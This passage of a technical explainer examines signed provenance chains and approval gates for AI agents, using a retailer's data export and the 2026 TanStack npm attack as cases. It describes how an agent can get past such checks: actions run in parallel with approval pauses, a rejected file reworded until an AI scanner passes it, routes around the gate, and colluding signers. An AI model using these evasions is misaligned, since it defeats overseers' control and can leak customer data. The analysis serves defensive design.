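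History checks alone don't close the direct route either. By default, any application can start the workflows of any other application in the same trust domain. Dapr 1.18 adds an access policy, and once an administrator loads one, Dapr refuses calls from any other application that the policy doesn't list. The policy lists callers by application, so a different workflow inside the payments application could still call the wire workflow, which needs the history to tell the callers apart. A dishonest payments developer could defeat the history check by naming an empty function "FraudCheck". On Kubernetes, from version 1.19, the certificates also identify the container images that ran the workflow, so the bank can check for an unapproved build.

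#### How much history to send

The caller can forward only its own history or its full lineage, which also includes everything it received from its own callers. Dapr recommends forwarding only the caller's own history when the receiver is less trusted or works under different compliance rules. This protects privacy, but it can also remove the evidence that a required check ran. If another application ran the fraud check before calling the payments workflow, and the payments workflow forwarded only its own history, the wire application would not receive the fraud check events and would have to refuse the transfer.

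Full lineage grows with every level of the workflow and can approach Dapr's default message limit of 4 MB. Dapr 1.18 pauses a workflow whose data exceed 95% of the limit. An administrator can resume it by raising the limit and restarting the sidecar. An agent that has made thousands of calls could therefore stall just before the payment.

#### A preview feature

Signing is off by default and is still a preview feature, which Dapr's *Preview features* defines as experimental when first released. It also requires mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. Without mutual TLS, the sidecar refuses to start according to Dapr's release announcement, but signing is silently disabled according to the signing documentation. The bank should test which of these happens before relying on signing, because Dapr also forwards unsigned history, with only a warning in the log.

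Signing cannot be switched on or off partway through a workflow. A sidecar with signing on cannot load workflows that began without signatures, so the bank has to let them finish or delete them before switching it on. If signing is later switched off, signed workflows cannot be loaded, which stops an attacker from evading the checks by disabling them.

### Content filters or human approvals in the chain

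Dapr's history shows which steps ran. The Internet-Draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, March 2026) instead tracks how each step changed the content. Every agent and filter signs an entry containing the digests of what it received and what it passed on. Each entry's output digest must equal the next entry's input digest, so an unrecorded change between them breaks the chain. For a rule-based filter, the entry also identifies the rule, which an auditor can rerun. The entries stay in a registry, and the token sent with a request contains only their Merkle root (a single digest that stands for all of them).

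This would help the retailer after a leak, because it could show whether a phone number survived the anonymising program or whether an agent added it later. It fits the gate less well, because the scanner turns a file into a report and the contract lookup never reads the file, so neither produces the digest that the next entry needs. Human approvals are not entries, although the token can refer to an approval.

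The draft's sample policies contain errors that matter to anyone who copies them:

- One requires a filter directly after every agent output. It rejects the draft's own full example, because the AI filter that follows the first agent has the same entry type as an agent.
- Another requires a later check by the safety filter Llama Guard for every AI output. No chain with an AI output can pass, because Llama Guard's own entry counts as an AI output and would need another check after it.
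- A third accepts any session in which a redaction rule ran at some point. It would pass even if an agent added dates of birth afterwards.

Krishnan and colleagues intend the full check mainly for investigations. When a request arrives, they would usually check only that the token contains a root and, where the policy requires it, what types of entry the registry holds. But they recommend the full check for high-risk actions such as deletions and transfers, and an export of customer data is also high-risk. If the registry is down, the retailer should block the export, because a root alone cannot show what the filters did.

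*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) puts people and agents in the same chain. Its example is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, with 11 signed events, six by people and five by agents. An official approves the system's boundaries, one agent collects an inventory, a compliance officer confirms it, another agent scans for vulnerabilities, a security officer accepts the remaining risks, and so on until the final authorisation. Because each event refers to the one before, the security officer's acceptance is tied to one particular scan.

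To verify an event, an outside assessor checks the signature of the person or agent. The assessor then gets Merkle proofs from a "proof server", which audits the logs, and checks the server's signature. The assessor repeats this procedure for the preceding event. As with other chains, these checks cannot reveal a missing step, such as the security officer's acceptance. The printed event format also omits the field for the preceding event, a field the method depends on.

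| | Intent Chain | Context Lineage Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| One record covers | A change to some content | An action or an approval |
| Link between records | Output digest equals next input digest | Reference to the preceding event |
| Human approval | Outside the chain | A signed event in the chain |
| Question it suits | Where did this phone number come from? | Who accepted this scan result? |

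For the retailer's gate, the second design is the better starting point because H is a required step. Neither design has test results, and both still need a signed workflow definition that lists what must be in the chain. The March version of the Intent Chain draft was set to expire on 19 September 2026.

### A 15-minute token and a six-hour approval

Suppose the scanner signs its token at 14:02 and the privacy officer approves the export at 20:02. Nennemann recommends that tokens expire 5 to 15 minutes after issue, and that verifiers reject any token issued more than 15 minutes earlier. A verifier following this advice would reject the scanner's token as a new message after 14:17. A gate that applied these limits to all four records would block nearly every export that had to wait for a person.

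The limits exist so that a thief who copies a token can use it for only a few minutes. Making every token last a day would remove that protection, so the retailer has to find another way.

#### Renewing the token

If the scanner issued a new token every 15 minutes, it would renew the token 24 times over the six hours, each time updating the token's time without rescanning the file. At 20:02 the gate would receive a token a few minutes old for a scan six hours old, and its age check would measure the time since the last renewal instead of the time since the scan. *From passports to power of attorney*, an essay on agent authorisation, raises the further objection that renewal continues even if the purpose no longer holds. If the partner cancelled the project at 16:00, the scanner would keep renewing the token.

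#### Running the check again

A new scan gives current evidence and takes little effort for P, but it would come after the officer's approval. That approval contains the digest of the 14:02 scan record, so a scan at 20:03 produces a record that the officer never approved. Asking for another approval could start another six-hour wait. The retailer can avoid this by running the scan when the officer opens the approval page, or by treating the late scan as an additional check on the same file digest while keeping the original scan as the evidence for H.

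For the contract lookup, repetition is more valuable. The file cannot change without changing its digest, but a contract can end during the afternoon.

#### Keeping evidence and permission apart

The best general solution is to store the records for as long as anyone may need them and give the export a separate permission that expires after a few minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The gate verifies the scanner's token and stores it as a record |
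| 14:17 | The token expires, but the record stays |
| 20:02 | The officer approves the same file for the same partner |
| 20:03 | The gate repeats the contract lookup, checks that the approval still stands, and issues a permission for this one export |
| 20:08 | The permission expires if the agent has not used it |

Nennemann's draft allows this, because an approval may refer to any parent that software has verified and stored, even if the parent's token has since expired. But the draft makes the lasting store optional, and without one the approval at 20:02 would have no parent to refer to. The workflow definition also has to state how old each record may be. For example, the retailer might accept a scan from any time that day but require a contract lookup from the last hour.

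In the example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a signed and anchored approval record likewise serves only as evidence against later denial or alteration, so the gate still has to run its status check at 20:03.

### Retries

Suppose the upload fails at 20:04 and the agent sends the same request again. A receiver that follows Nennemann's draft must reject the token because it has already received that identifier. The receiver can't distinguish a legitimate retry from a replay, so the agent needs a new token for the new attempt. The records of A, P, L and H can stay as they are.

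When someone reruns a workflow, Dapr sends the receiver the same history as in the original run. The old approval arrives again with a valid signature, so the wire application has to keep its own list of approvals it has already used.

Reece adds a reason for the gate to mark an approval as used only after its other checks. If a refused request used up the approval, anyone able to submit requests could use up approvals by sending almost correct requests, such as the right file with the wrong partner. The logs would show the gate correctly refusing bad requests, while the officer had to keep approving the same export. When nobody knows whether an upload arrived, Reece requires the sender to find out what happened to the first attempt before trying again.

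### Revoked keys and replaced roots

At 17:00, while the officer is still deciding, the contractor discovers that someone has stolen the scanner's key, so the contractor revokes it. Nennemann's draft keeps tokens recorded before the revocation as history and recommends marking them for audit, but no new token may refer to them. The approval at 20:02 therefore can't use the 14:02 scan. The contractor has to scan the file again with a new key, and the officer has to see the new report.

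Exports that have already gone out are harder to deal with, because the theft happened before the revocation. If the thief had the key from Monday and the contractor revoked it on Wednesday, the retailer should doubt every scan from those days. The time written in a record doesn't prove when it was signed, since the thief could sign a false scan on Wednesday and date it the previous week. A copy in an outside log from before the theft would prove that the record was signed before then. If a scan has no such copy, the retailer can use the recorded digests to find the exported files and scan them again.

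Within one company, the gate can check every key against a central registry, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's system, where administrators can revoke a key instantly. Between companies, Reece wants the receiver to decide without contacting the sender, because a call for each request would be slow, fail whenever the sender's service was down, and reveal when and where the sender's agents were working. The receiver has to rely on a stored revocation list and must refuse requests when the list is too old. If the receiver allows a list to be an hour old, it may accept a stolen key for up to an hour after revocation. If the limit is five minutes, every export is blocked when the list service is down for longer than that.

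Certificates also expire routinely. Dapr's sidecars get new ones regularly, and old signatures remain valid because the old certificates stay with the history. The root certificate that Dapr creates, on which all the others depend, lasts one year by default. But if a signed workflow is still running when the bank switches to a root with a new key, the workflow fails with the error SignatureVerificationFailed, and Dapr offers no way to re-sign the old history.

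Dapr recommends renewing the certificates under the same root key, or letting all signed workflows finish before changing it. If someone stole the root key, the bank would have to replace it at once, and every signed payment in progress would fail. Keeping workflows short reduces the number that would fail. For finished workflows, the bank should archive the old root certificate and have an outside service timestamp the last signatures, so that an auditor can still check them with separate software. Reece adds that if the records must last for many years, the signatures may also have to withstand a future quantum computer.

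### Emergency exceptions

Suppose a fraud is under way, the partner needs customer data to trace it, and the scanner is down. A rule without exceptions would block the export. An administrator who knows the partner server's password could send the file anyway, and nobody would have a record of it.

Rajagopalan and Rao offer an alternative in MAPL. Their sample policy "emergency:incident" lasts two hours and requires an attestation named "ciso_approved" from the chief information security officer. It inherits the company's base policy, so the agent still needs an authenticated user and still cannot read credentials.

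MAPL has no override by design, so an emergency policy cannot cancel a scan that another applicable policy requires. Instead, administrators create a temporary group with its own rules. In the earlier example, the company's policy required H, the data team's required P and the export tool's required L. An emergency group outside the data team would still need H and L, but the security officer's approval would replace P. If the company had put P in its base policy, no emergency group could drop it. The retailer therefore has to decide beforehand which checks it may need to do without.

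The sample's attestation has only a name, so one approval could cover every file the group may export during the two hours. The attestation should specify the file's digest, the partner and the incident. The policy should also have a start time, because without it a policy written the day before would last far longer than two hours.

The unrecorded override works even when the gate is down, and nobody has to reach the security officer at three in the morning. But an investigator could not tell it from a theft, and it doesn't expire on its own. It also depends on a password that always bypasses the gate, so an agent or attacker who finds it could use it at any time. For most companies the recorded exception is clearly better, provided that it can work during an outage. To make that possible, the retailer should name deputies for the security officer and keep one sealed password that takes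 two people to open, sets off an alarm when used, and is changed afterwards.

The record should state that no scan took place and who accepted the risk, as the security officer does in the FedRAMP example. A false "scan passed" entry would hide the file that most needs checking, even though the gate could process it more easily. Once the scanner is running again, the retailer can use the digest in the record to find that file and scan it. If the scan finds personal data that should not have gone out, the retailer can ask the partner to delete its copy.

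## What a valid chain proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the partner's auditor receives the four records for run 7731 and finds every signature, link and digest in order. What the auditor can conclude depends on six assumptions:

1. Nobody can forge a signature or produce two files with the same digest.
2. Only the attestors can use their keys.
3. The attestors sign only true statements.
4. The gate follows its procedure correctly.
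5. Customer data cannot reach a partner except through the gate.
6. The workflow definition lists the right steps, in the right order, with the right performers.

If all six are true, every export came after the required steps, and those steps covered the same data in a permitted order. For example, an exported file went through the gate (5), which released it only after finding a scan record with the file's digest, as the definition requires (4 and 6). The scanner signed that record (1 and 2), and the statement in it is true (3). No other file has that digest (1), so the scanner examined this file and found no personal data in it. The officer's record contains the digest of the scan record, so the approval came after the scan.

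Even then, the auditor learns only what the scanner found, and the file may contain something it missed. A fact can also change after the check, for instance if the contract ends just before the upload. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a similar gate for software releases and medical prescriptions and gives every attestation an expiry time. This shortens the gap between check and action but, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, does not close it.

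The table shows what could happen to the export if one assumption is false and the other five hold.

| False assumption | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cryptography | The agent prepares two files with the same digest, submits the harmless one for the checks and exports the other | Nothing in the chain, because the digests match |
| Safe keys | A thief uses the scanner's key to sign a clean result for a file that nobody scanned | The scanner's own log, if it lists every scan |
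| Truthful attestors | The scanner's operator signs "no personal data found" without running the scan | A second scan of the file, if it contains personal data |
| A working gate | A bug skips the digest comparison, and the agent exports a file with dates of birth added after approval | The records, which still contain the old digest |
| No other route | The agent emails the file to the partner | The mail server's log, since the gate has no entry |
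| A right definition | The owner signs a definition without P, a weakness that in-toto's specification also admits | A reader who knows that a scan was necessary |

### The gate has to be the only route

The fifth assumption, complete mediation, is hard to establish because it concerns everything outside the gate. The retailer can test the gate with bad records, but these tests can't rule out a forgotten route around it.

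Agent frameworks, the software libraries that run an agent's tool calls, often contain such a route. Most offer an approval feature that pauses before a sensitive action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small programs that used no language model. Five of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the action awaiting approval, and another action that had started in parallel went ahead. If that action was an email, the reviewer could reject the plan and the email would still have gone out. (The sixth framework, CrewAI, offers only review afterwards.)

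Khan then tested real models on unmodified frameworks, and an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model requested the approval and the other action together. How often models do so depends on the task. In a separate measurement the rate reached 14%, but on τ-bench's customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. The flaw may therefore go unnoticed in ordinary use until an attacker's instructions make the agent request both at once.

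At the retailer, the agent might ask for approval and call the export in the same reply. If the retailer relied on the framework's pause, the file could be uploaded while the officer was still reading the report. The gate described earlier would block the upload because no approval record would exist yet. It would not block an email that the agent sent in parallel, unless email also went through a gate.

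Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve any action with outside effects before it can proceed. It blocked all the violations in Khan's tests and added about one millisecond to each write. Khan says this result depends on complete mediation, meaning that no such action can bypass SoundGate. SoundGate can have the operating system enforce this for network traffic, but a malicious tool could still pass data through shared files or shared memory.

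Claims of complete mediation therefore need careful reading. *Causality Laundering* (2026) makes this claim because its monitor is the only connection between the model and its tools in the assumed installation. If an administrator gave the agent a second connection, the claim would be false even though the monitor had not changed. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a monitor inside an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" and discloses six paths without a check.

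A gate that checks tool calls can also miss what a tool does while it runs. If the agent starts a script, the script may open its own connection to the partner. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that every program must make to the operating system to open a file or use the network. It can block one request inside a script and let the rest of the script continue. Fixed rules decide some requests, and a language model decides the others. The model can extend permission for one file to its whole folder. For customer data, the retailer would do better with a fixed rule that allows outgoing connections to partners only from the gate's machine.

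### The npm attack of May 2026

An attack on software packages shows that a harmful action can have a valid record. npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, and TanStack is a group of open-source libraries distributed through it. An automated workflow on GitHub tests and then publishes each TanStack release. npm attaches build provenance, a signed attestation that identifies the repository, workflow and platform that built the package. In terms of the retailer example, the tests are a required step, publishing is E, and the registry is the gate.

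TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026. Installing one ran a program that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. The program also published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. The attack led to a ransom incident at the software company Grafana Labs. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intruders reached only the company's GitHub environment, not its customers' production systems.

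The malicious TanStack packages all carried valid provenance. The attacker's code ran inside the legitimate publishing workflow and took the short-lived credential that identified the workflow to npm and the signing service. The attacker did not forge a signature or, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), change the workflow. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build platform.

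The workflow also enforced its own rule of "tests before publishing" at its official publishing step, which it skipped in both runs because the tests failed. But any code in the workflow could reach the credential, so the attacker's code could upload packages directly to npm without passing the tests. The cryptography and the registry's checks worked as designed, but safe keys and complete mediation had both failed.

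#### Build levels 2 and 3

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project that defines security levels for software builds, published an analysis of the attack. Level 1 of its build track requires only that provenance exist. The next two levels differ mainly in how well the platform protects that provenance from the build it describes, as version 1.2 of SLSA's specification sets out:

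| | Build level 2 | Build level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the provenance | The build platform, with exceptions for some fields | The platform generates or verifies nearly every field |
| Protection against tampering | Some control, of any strength | Strong resistance to forgery |
| Signing secrets | Preferably available only to the platform | Out of reach of the build steps |
| Influence of one build on another | No requirement | None, even through a shared cache |

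Level 2 is meant to deter people who would face legal or financial consequences for tampering, so it offers little protection against an anonymous attacker. But it does prevent someone from publishing an impostor package with provenance from a repository they do not control.

SLSA's analysis finds that the attack broke three isolation requirements of level 3:

- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
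- A build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, such as a signing key.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

Unit 42 describes the provenance as level 3, while SLSA says npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its highest level, but the published requirements support its position. An attestation can be valid even if it comes from a platform that does not meet level 3.

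SLSA also says that a level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That is plausible, since such a platform would have blocked both the false cache entries and access to the credential. It would not help if the source code were malicious, because level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. Unit 42 describes such a case from 1 June, in which an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code without review. The normal pipeline built at least 32 infected packages from that code, and their provenance was also valid. To prevent this, a registry would need evidence of code review as well as of the build.

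#### The expected builder and the failed runs

A common recommendation is to accept a package only if its provenance identifies the expected builder, not just any valid one. That check would have passed in this case because the repository, workflow and platform were all as expected. It identifies the pipeline but can't establish what code ran inside it.

The status of the runs was a better clue, because both ended in "failure" even though new packages appeared while they were running. SLSA says an alert for this combination would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared.

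The times in TanStack's account also show why checking a run's status at the moment of publishing would not have been enough. The first packages reached npm at 19:20:39, and their run ended at 19:20:47. The second set arrived at 19:26:14, and its run ended at 19:26:20. Neither run had a final status when npm accepted its packages. To block them, the registry would have had to hold each set for six to eight seconds until its run ended, then reject it because the run had failed.

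Even this check would have worked only because the attacker's program happened to break the tests. If the tests had passed, the status would have been "success". TanStack counts the broken tests as luck and says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. SLSA suggests a stronger check, in which an independent party builds the package from the same source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, the two packages should be identical, and an infected one would differ.

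TanStack has since changed its workflows, and heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that only core maintainers can now edit them. The retailer should check its own system for the same weakness. If the agent and the scanner share a machine, malicious code that reaches the agent may be able to use the scanner's key or replace files the scanner loads. The scanner should run on a separate machine, receive nothing from the agent except the file, and keep its key where the scanning program cannot read it.

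### Trying until the scan passes

In the npm attack, someone had to break into a build. An agent can also get a bad file past a check by trying again. Suppose the scanner is an AI filter that misses unsafe content 46% of the time, the rate for Llama Guard in Jin and colleagues' tests. The scanner rejects a file, so the agent rewords a few comment fields and submits the new version. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

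1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each version has probability p of getting past the scanner, the chance that the scanner catches all k versions is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.46 and k = 3, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.54³ = 0.84. A scanner that stops 54% of unsafe files on the first attempt therefore lets 84% of them through within three attempts.

| Attempts | Scanner misses 46% | Scanner misses 10% | Scanner misses 1% |
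|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 84% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 10% |

Each version has a new digest, and the gate checks only for a scan record that matches the digest of the file in the request. It finds a valid clean result for the third version, but not the two earlier rejections, which are recorded under other digests. The digest rule stops the agent from changing a file after approval, but here it also hides that the file is a reworded version of a rejected one.

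#### A limit on failed attempts

If the chain keeps the failures, the workflow definition can limit them. Let F stand for a scan that found personal data, and let Y mean "at the previous event". The rule

G (E → ¬O (F ∧ Y O F))

allows an export only if the run contains no more than one failed scan. After a second failure, the retailer could require the privacy officer to compare the rejected versions before the agent may start again.

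The scanner has to record these failures, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave them out. It should also count each attempt before returning the result, so that a crash or a cancelled request doesn't give the agent an uncounted attempt. Shivakumar and colleagues do the same in Agenra, where every attempt reduces the agent's allowance before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails.

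The agent could also start a new run to reset the count, so the limit should apply to the customer table and the partner across all runs, not just run 7731. Tying the count to the digest of customers.csv would not be enough, since the agent could also change one character in that file to get a new digest.

An agent that removes a phone number after a failed scan is doing what the retailer wants, but a strict limit on attempts would block the corrected file too. A limit also doesn't make the scanner more accurate. Allowing two attempts instead of three reduces the chance of a miss from 84% to 71%, and even a single attempt leaves a 46% chance. With a scanner that has a 1% miss rate, the chance would be 3% even with three attempts.

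#### Why real attempts may not be independent

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that it may not fit attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. If the scanner always misses the same 46% of unsafe files, however the agent rewords them, the chance of getting an unsafe file through stays at 46% after any number of attempts. If the agent learns from each refusal, its chance after three attempts may be well above 84%. For example, if the scanner returns the error "phone number in row 212", the agent can write that number out in words. Detailed error messages like this also help an honest agent repair the file.

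The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives about 38% with ten, which is fairly close, and 99% with 100, which is much too pessimistic. Evidently the attacks kept failing in some cases, however often the attacker tried.

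Adding a second AI scanner raises the same problem. If two scanners each miss 46% of unsafe files, both miss 21% when their misses are independent, but 46% when they miss exactly the same files. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found overlapping failures among coding agents given long series of requests. When two models both failed somewhere in the same series, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Repeated attempts by one model were not independent either. The models completed 39% to 67% of the series per attempt on average, and 60% to 84% in at least one of eight attempts. Independent attempts would have brought even the weakest model to about 98%. These are programming tasks, so the numbers don't transfer to scanners, but the retailer shouldn't multiply two miss rates without first testing both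 scanners on the same files. A conventional program that searches for digit patterns may be a better second check than another language model.

### What the chain can omit

The retailer's chain begins with A, which takes customers.csv as its input. Suppose the agent built that file itself and added a table of confidential customer complaints. The anonymising program removes the names, the scan finds no phone numbers, and the officer approves what appears to be an ordinary sales file. All four records are true, but the complaints don't appear in any of them.

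A parent reference in an Execution Context Token can be missing in the same way. Nennemann says that no mechanism can force an agent to declare everything that influenced its work, and suggests that auditors compare the declared graph with the pattern they expect. In this example, auditors would not detect the missing source that way, because it is not part of the expected pattern.

A separate recorder could list every file and message the agent received before it wrote customers.csv. The list would include the complaints table, but also material that had no effect on the file. For the export, it is simpler to limit the agent to choosing among approved tables and have the database service create and sign customers.csv. The record for A can then refer to the database's record. This accounts for the data in the file, but not for other influences on the agent, such as an email that persuaded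 it to choose this partner.

### When signers work together

A single signer can make a false statement about its own step, but it needs help to falsify another signer's. Nennemann notes that one malicious agent cannot invent parent records, because the verifier requires them to exist, but several agents working together could invent an entire history. If a contractor runs both A and P, as in the earlier example, it can sign both records without doing any of the work, and the digests would still match and the order would still be right.

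Counting signatures is therefore misleading. The contractor's two signatures give the retailer assurance from only one party. The same is true if two departments sign separately but one administrator controls both keys. Salfeld-Nebgen requires a separate, independent source for each precondition, but lists that independence as an assumption the gate cannot verify.

The retailer can make collusion harder by choosing a scanner that neither the contractor nor the agent's operator controls. For sensitive files, the definition could require two scans by different organisations. Nennemann also recommends that someone independent of the agents keep the ledger and that auditors compare several copies. The comparison would expose truncated or forked histories, but not false records that the colluding parties had sent identically to every copy.

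### Checks that test nothing relevant

A step can run as reported and still provide no useful evidence. Suppose the anonymising program replaces phone numbers with an encoding that anyone can reverse. The scanner searches for digit patterns and correctly reports none, but the partner decodes the numbers in a few seconds. Or suppose the scanner stops after the first 10,000 rows of a larger file and reports no findings. In both cases the chain is valid and the attestor has made no false statement.

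Shivakumar and colleagues found a similar gap in their rule for outgoing messages. The rule checks that the sanitising tool produced the text, but not what the tool received. An agent could therefore run an attacker's text through the tool and send the result, which would also use up the agent's only permitted release. A second rule, requiring the tool's input to come from the private report, blocked this and still allowed all six legitimate orderings of the task.

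The retailer could require the scan record to include the number of rows read, the kinds of data searched for and the version of the rules used, and the gate could compare the row count with the number of rows in the file. The retailer could also test the scanner every day on files containing known phone numbers in several formats, and block all exports if it misses one. These tests cover only the formats someone thought to include, so they reduce the risk of an empty check but don't remove it.

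Even a good check of each file can miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose one export contains postcodes, birth years and purchases, and another contains postcodes, birth years and job titles. Neither identifies anyone, but a partner who combines them might identify many customers. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this limit for cases where an agent divides a harmful goal into legitimate steps. To detect the combination, the gate would need a record of everything the partner had already received and a rule about which kinds of data must not go to the same partner.

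### Specific compromises and the evidence they leave

Defenders of provenance chains can reply that the failures in this section are harder to cause than the original problem. Without a gate, the agent can skip the scan by not calling it, whereas bypassing a gate requires someone to steal a key, corrupt an attestor, change the definition or find a route around the gate. The retailer can guard against each of these acts, and the signed records help investigators identify whose key signed the false statement and which files it covered.

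The reply is convincing for the failures the gate targets, such as a forgotten scan, a planted instruction to skip the scan, or an edited record. Even level 2 provenance rules out impostor packages from other repositories, although it did not stop the attack on TanStack.

A valid chain is much weaker against poor-quality checks. A scanner that misses 46% of unsafe files can let harm through without an attacker, as can a tired officer or a workflow definition that omits a step. The records from such a run look just like those from a good one. Hidden influences can also be innocent, as when an agent combines two tables because that seems helpful. In these cases, the chain identifies who performed the check and on which file, which helps after someone discovers the harm but gives no warning beforehand.

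Someone also has to see the evidence in time to act on it. In the npm attack, the failed runs were already on record when the researcher reported the malicious packages, but TanStack had no alert for them. By then the packages had been available for half an hour, and anyone who had installed one had to treat their machine as potentially compromised. The retailer cannot recall leaked customer data, so a signature that identifies the culprit a week later mainly helps prevent the next leak.

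The gate records only the requests it receives, so if data leaves by another route, the chain contains no evidence of it. The retailer can look for these transfers by comparing the gate's list of releases with the partner's list of files received and with the logs of its own mail and network servers. If a file is on the partner's list but not on the gate's, it must have left by another route, which someone needs to find and close.
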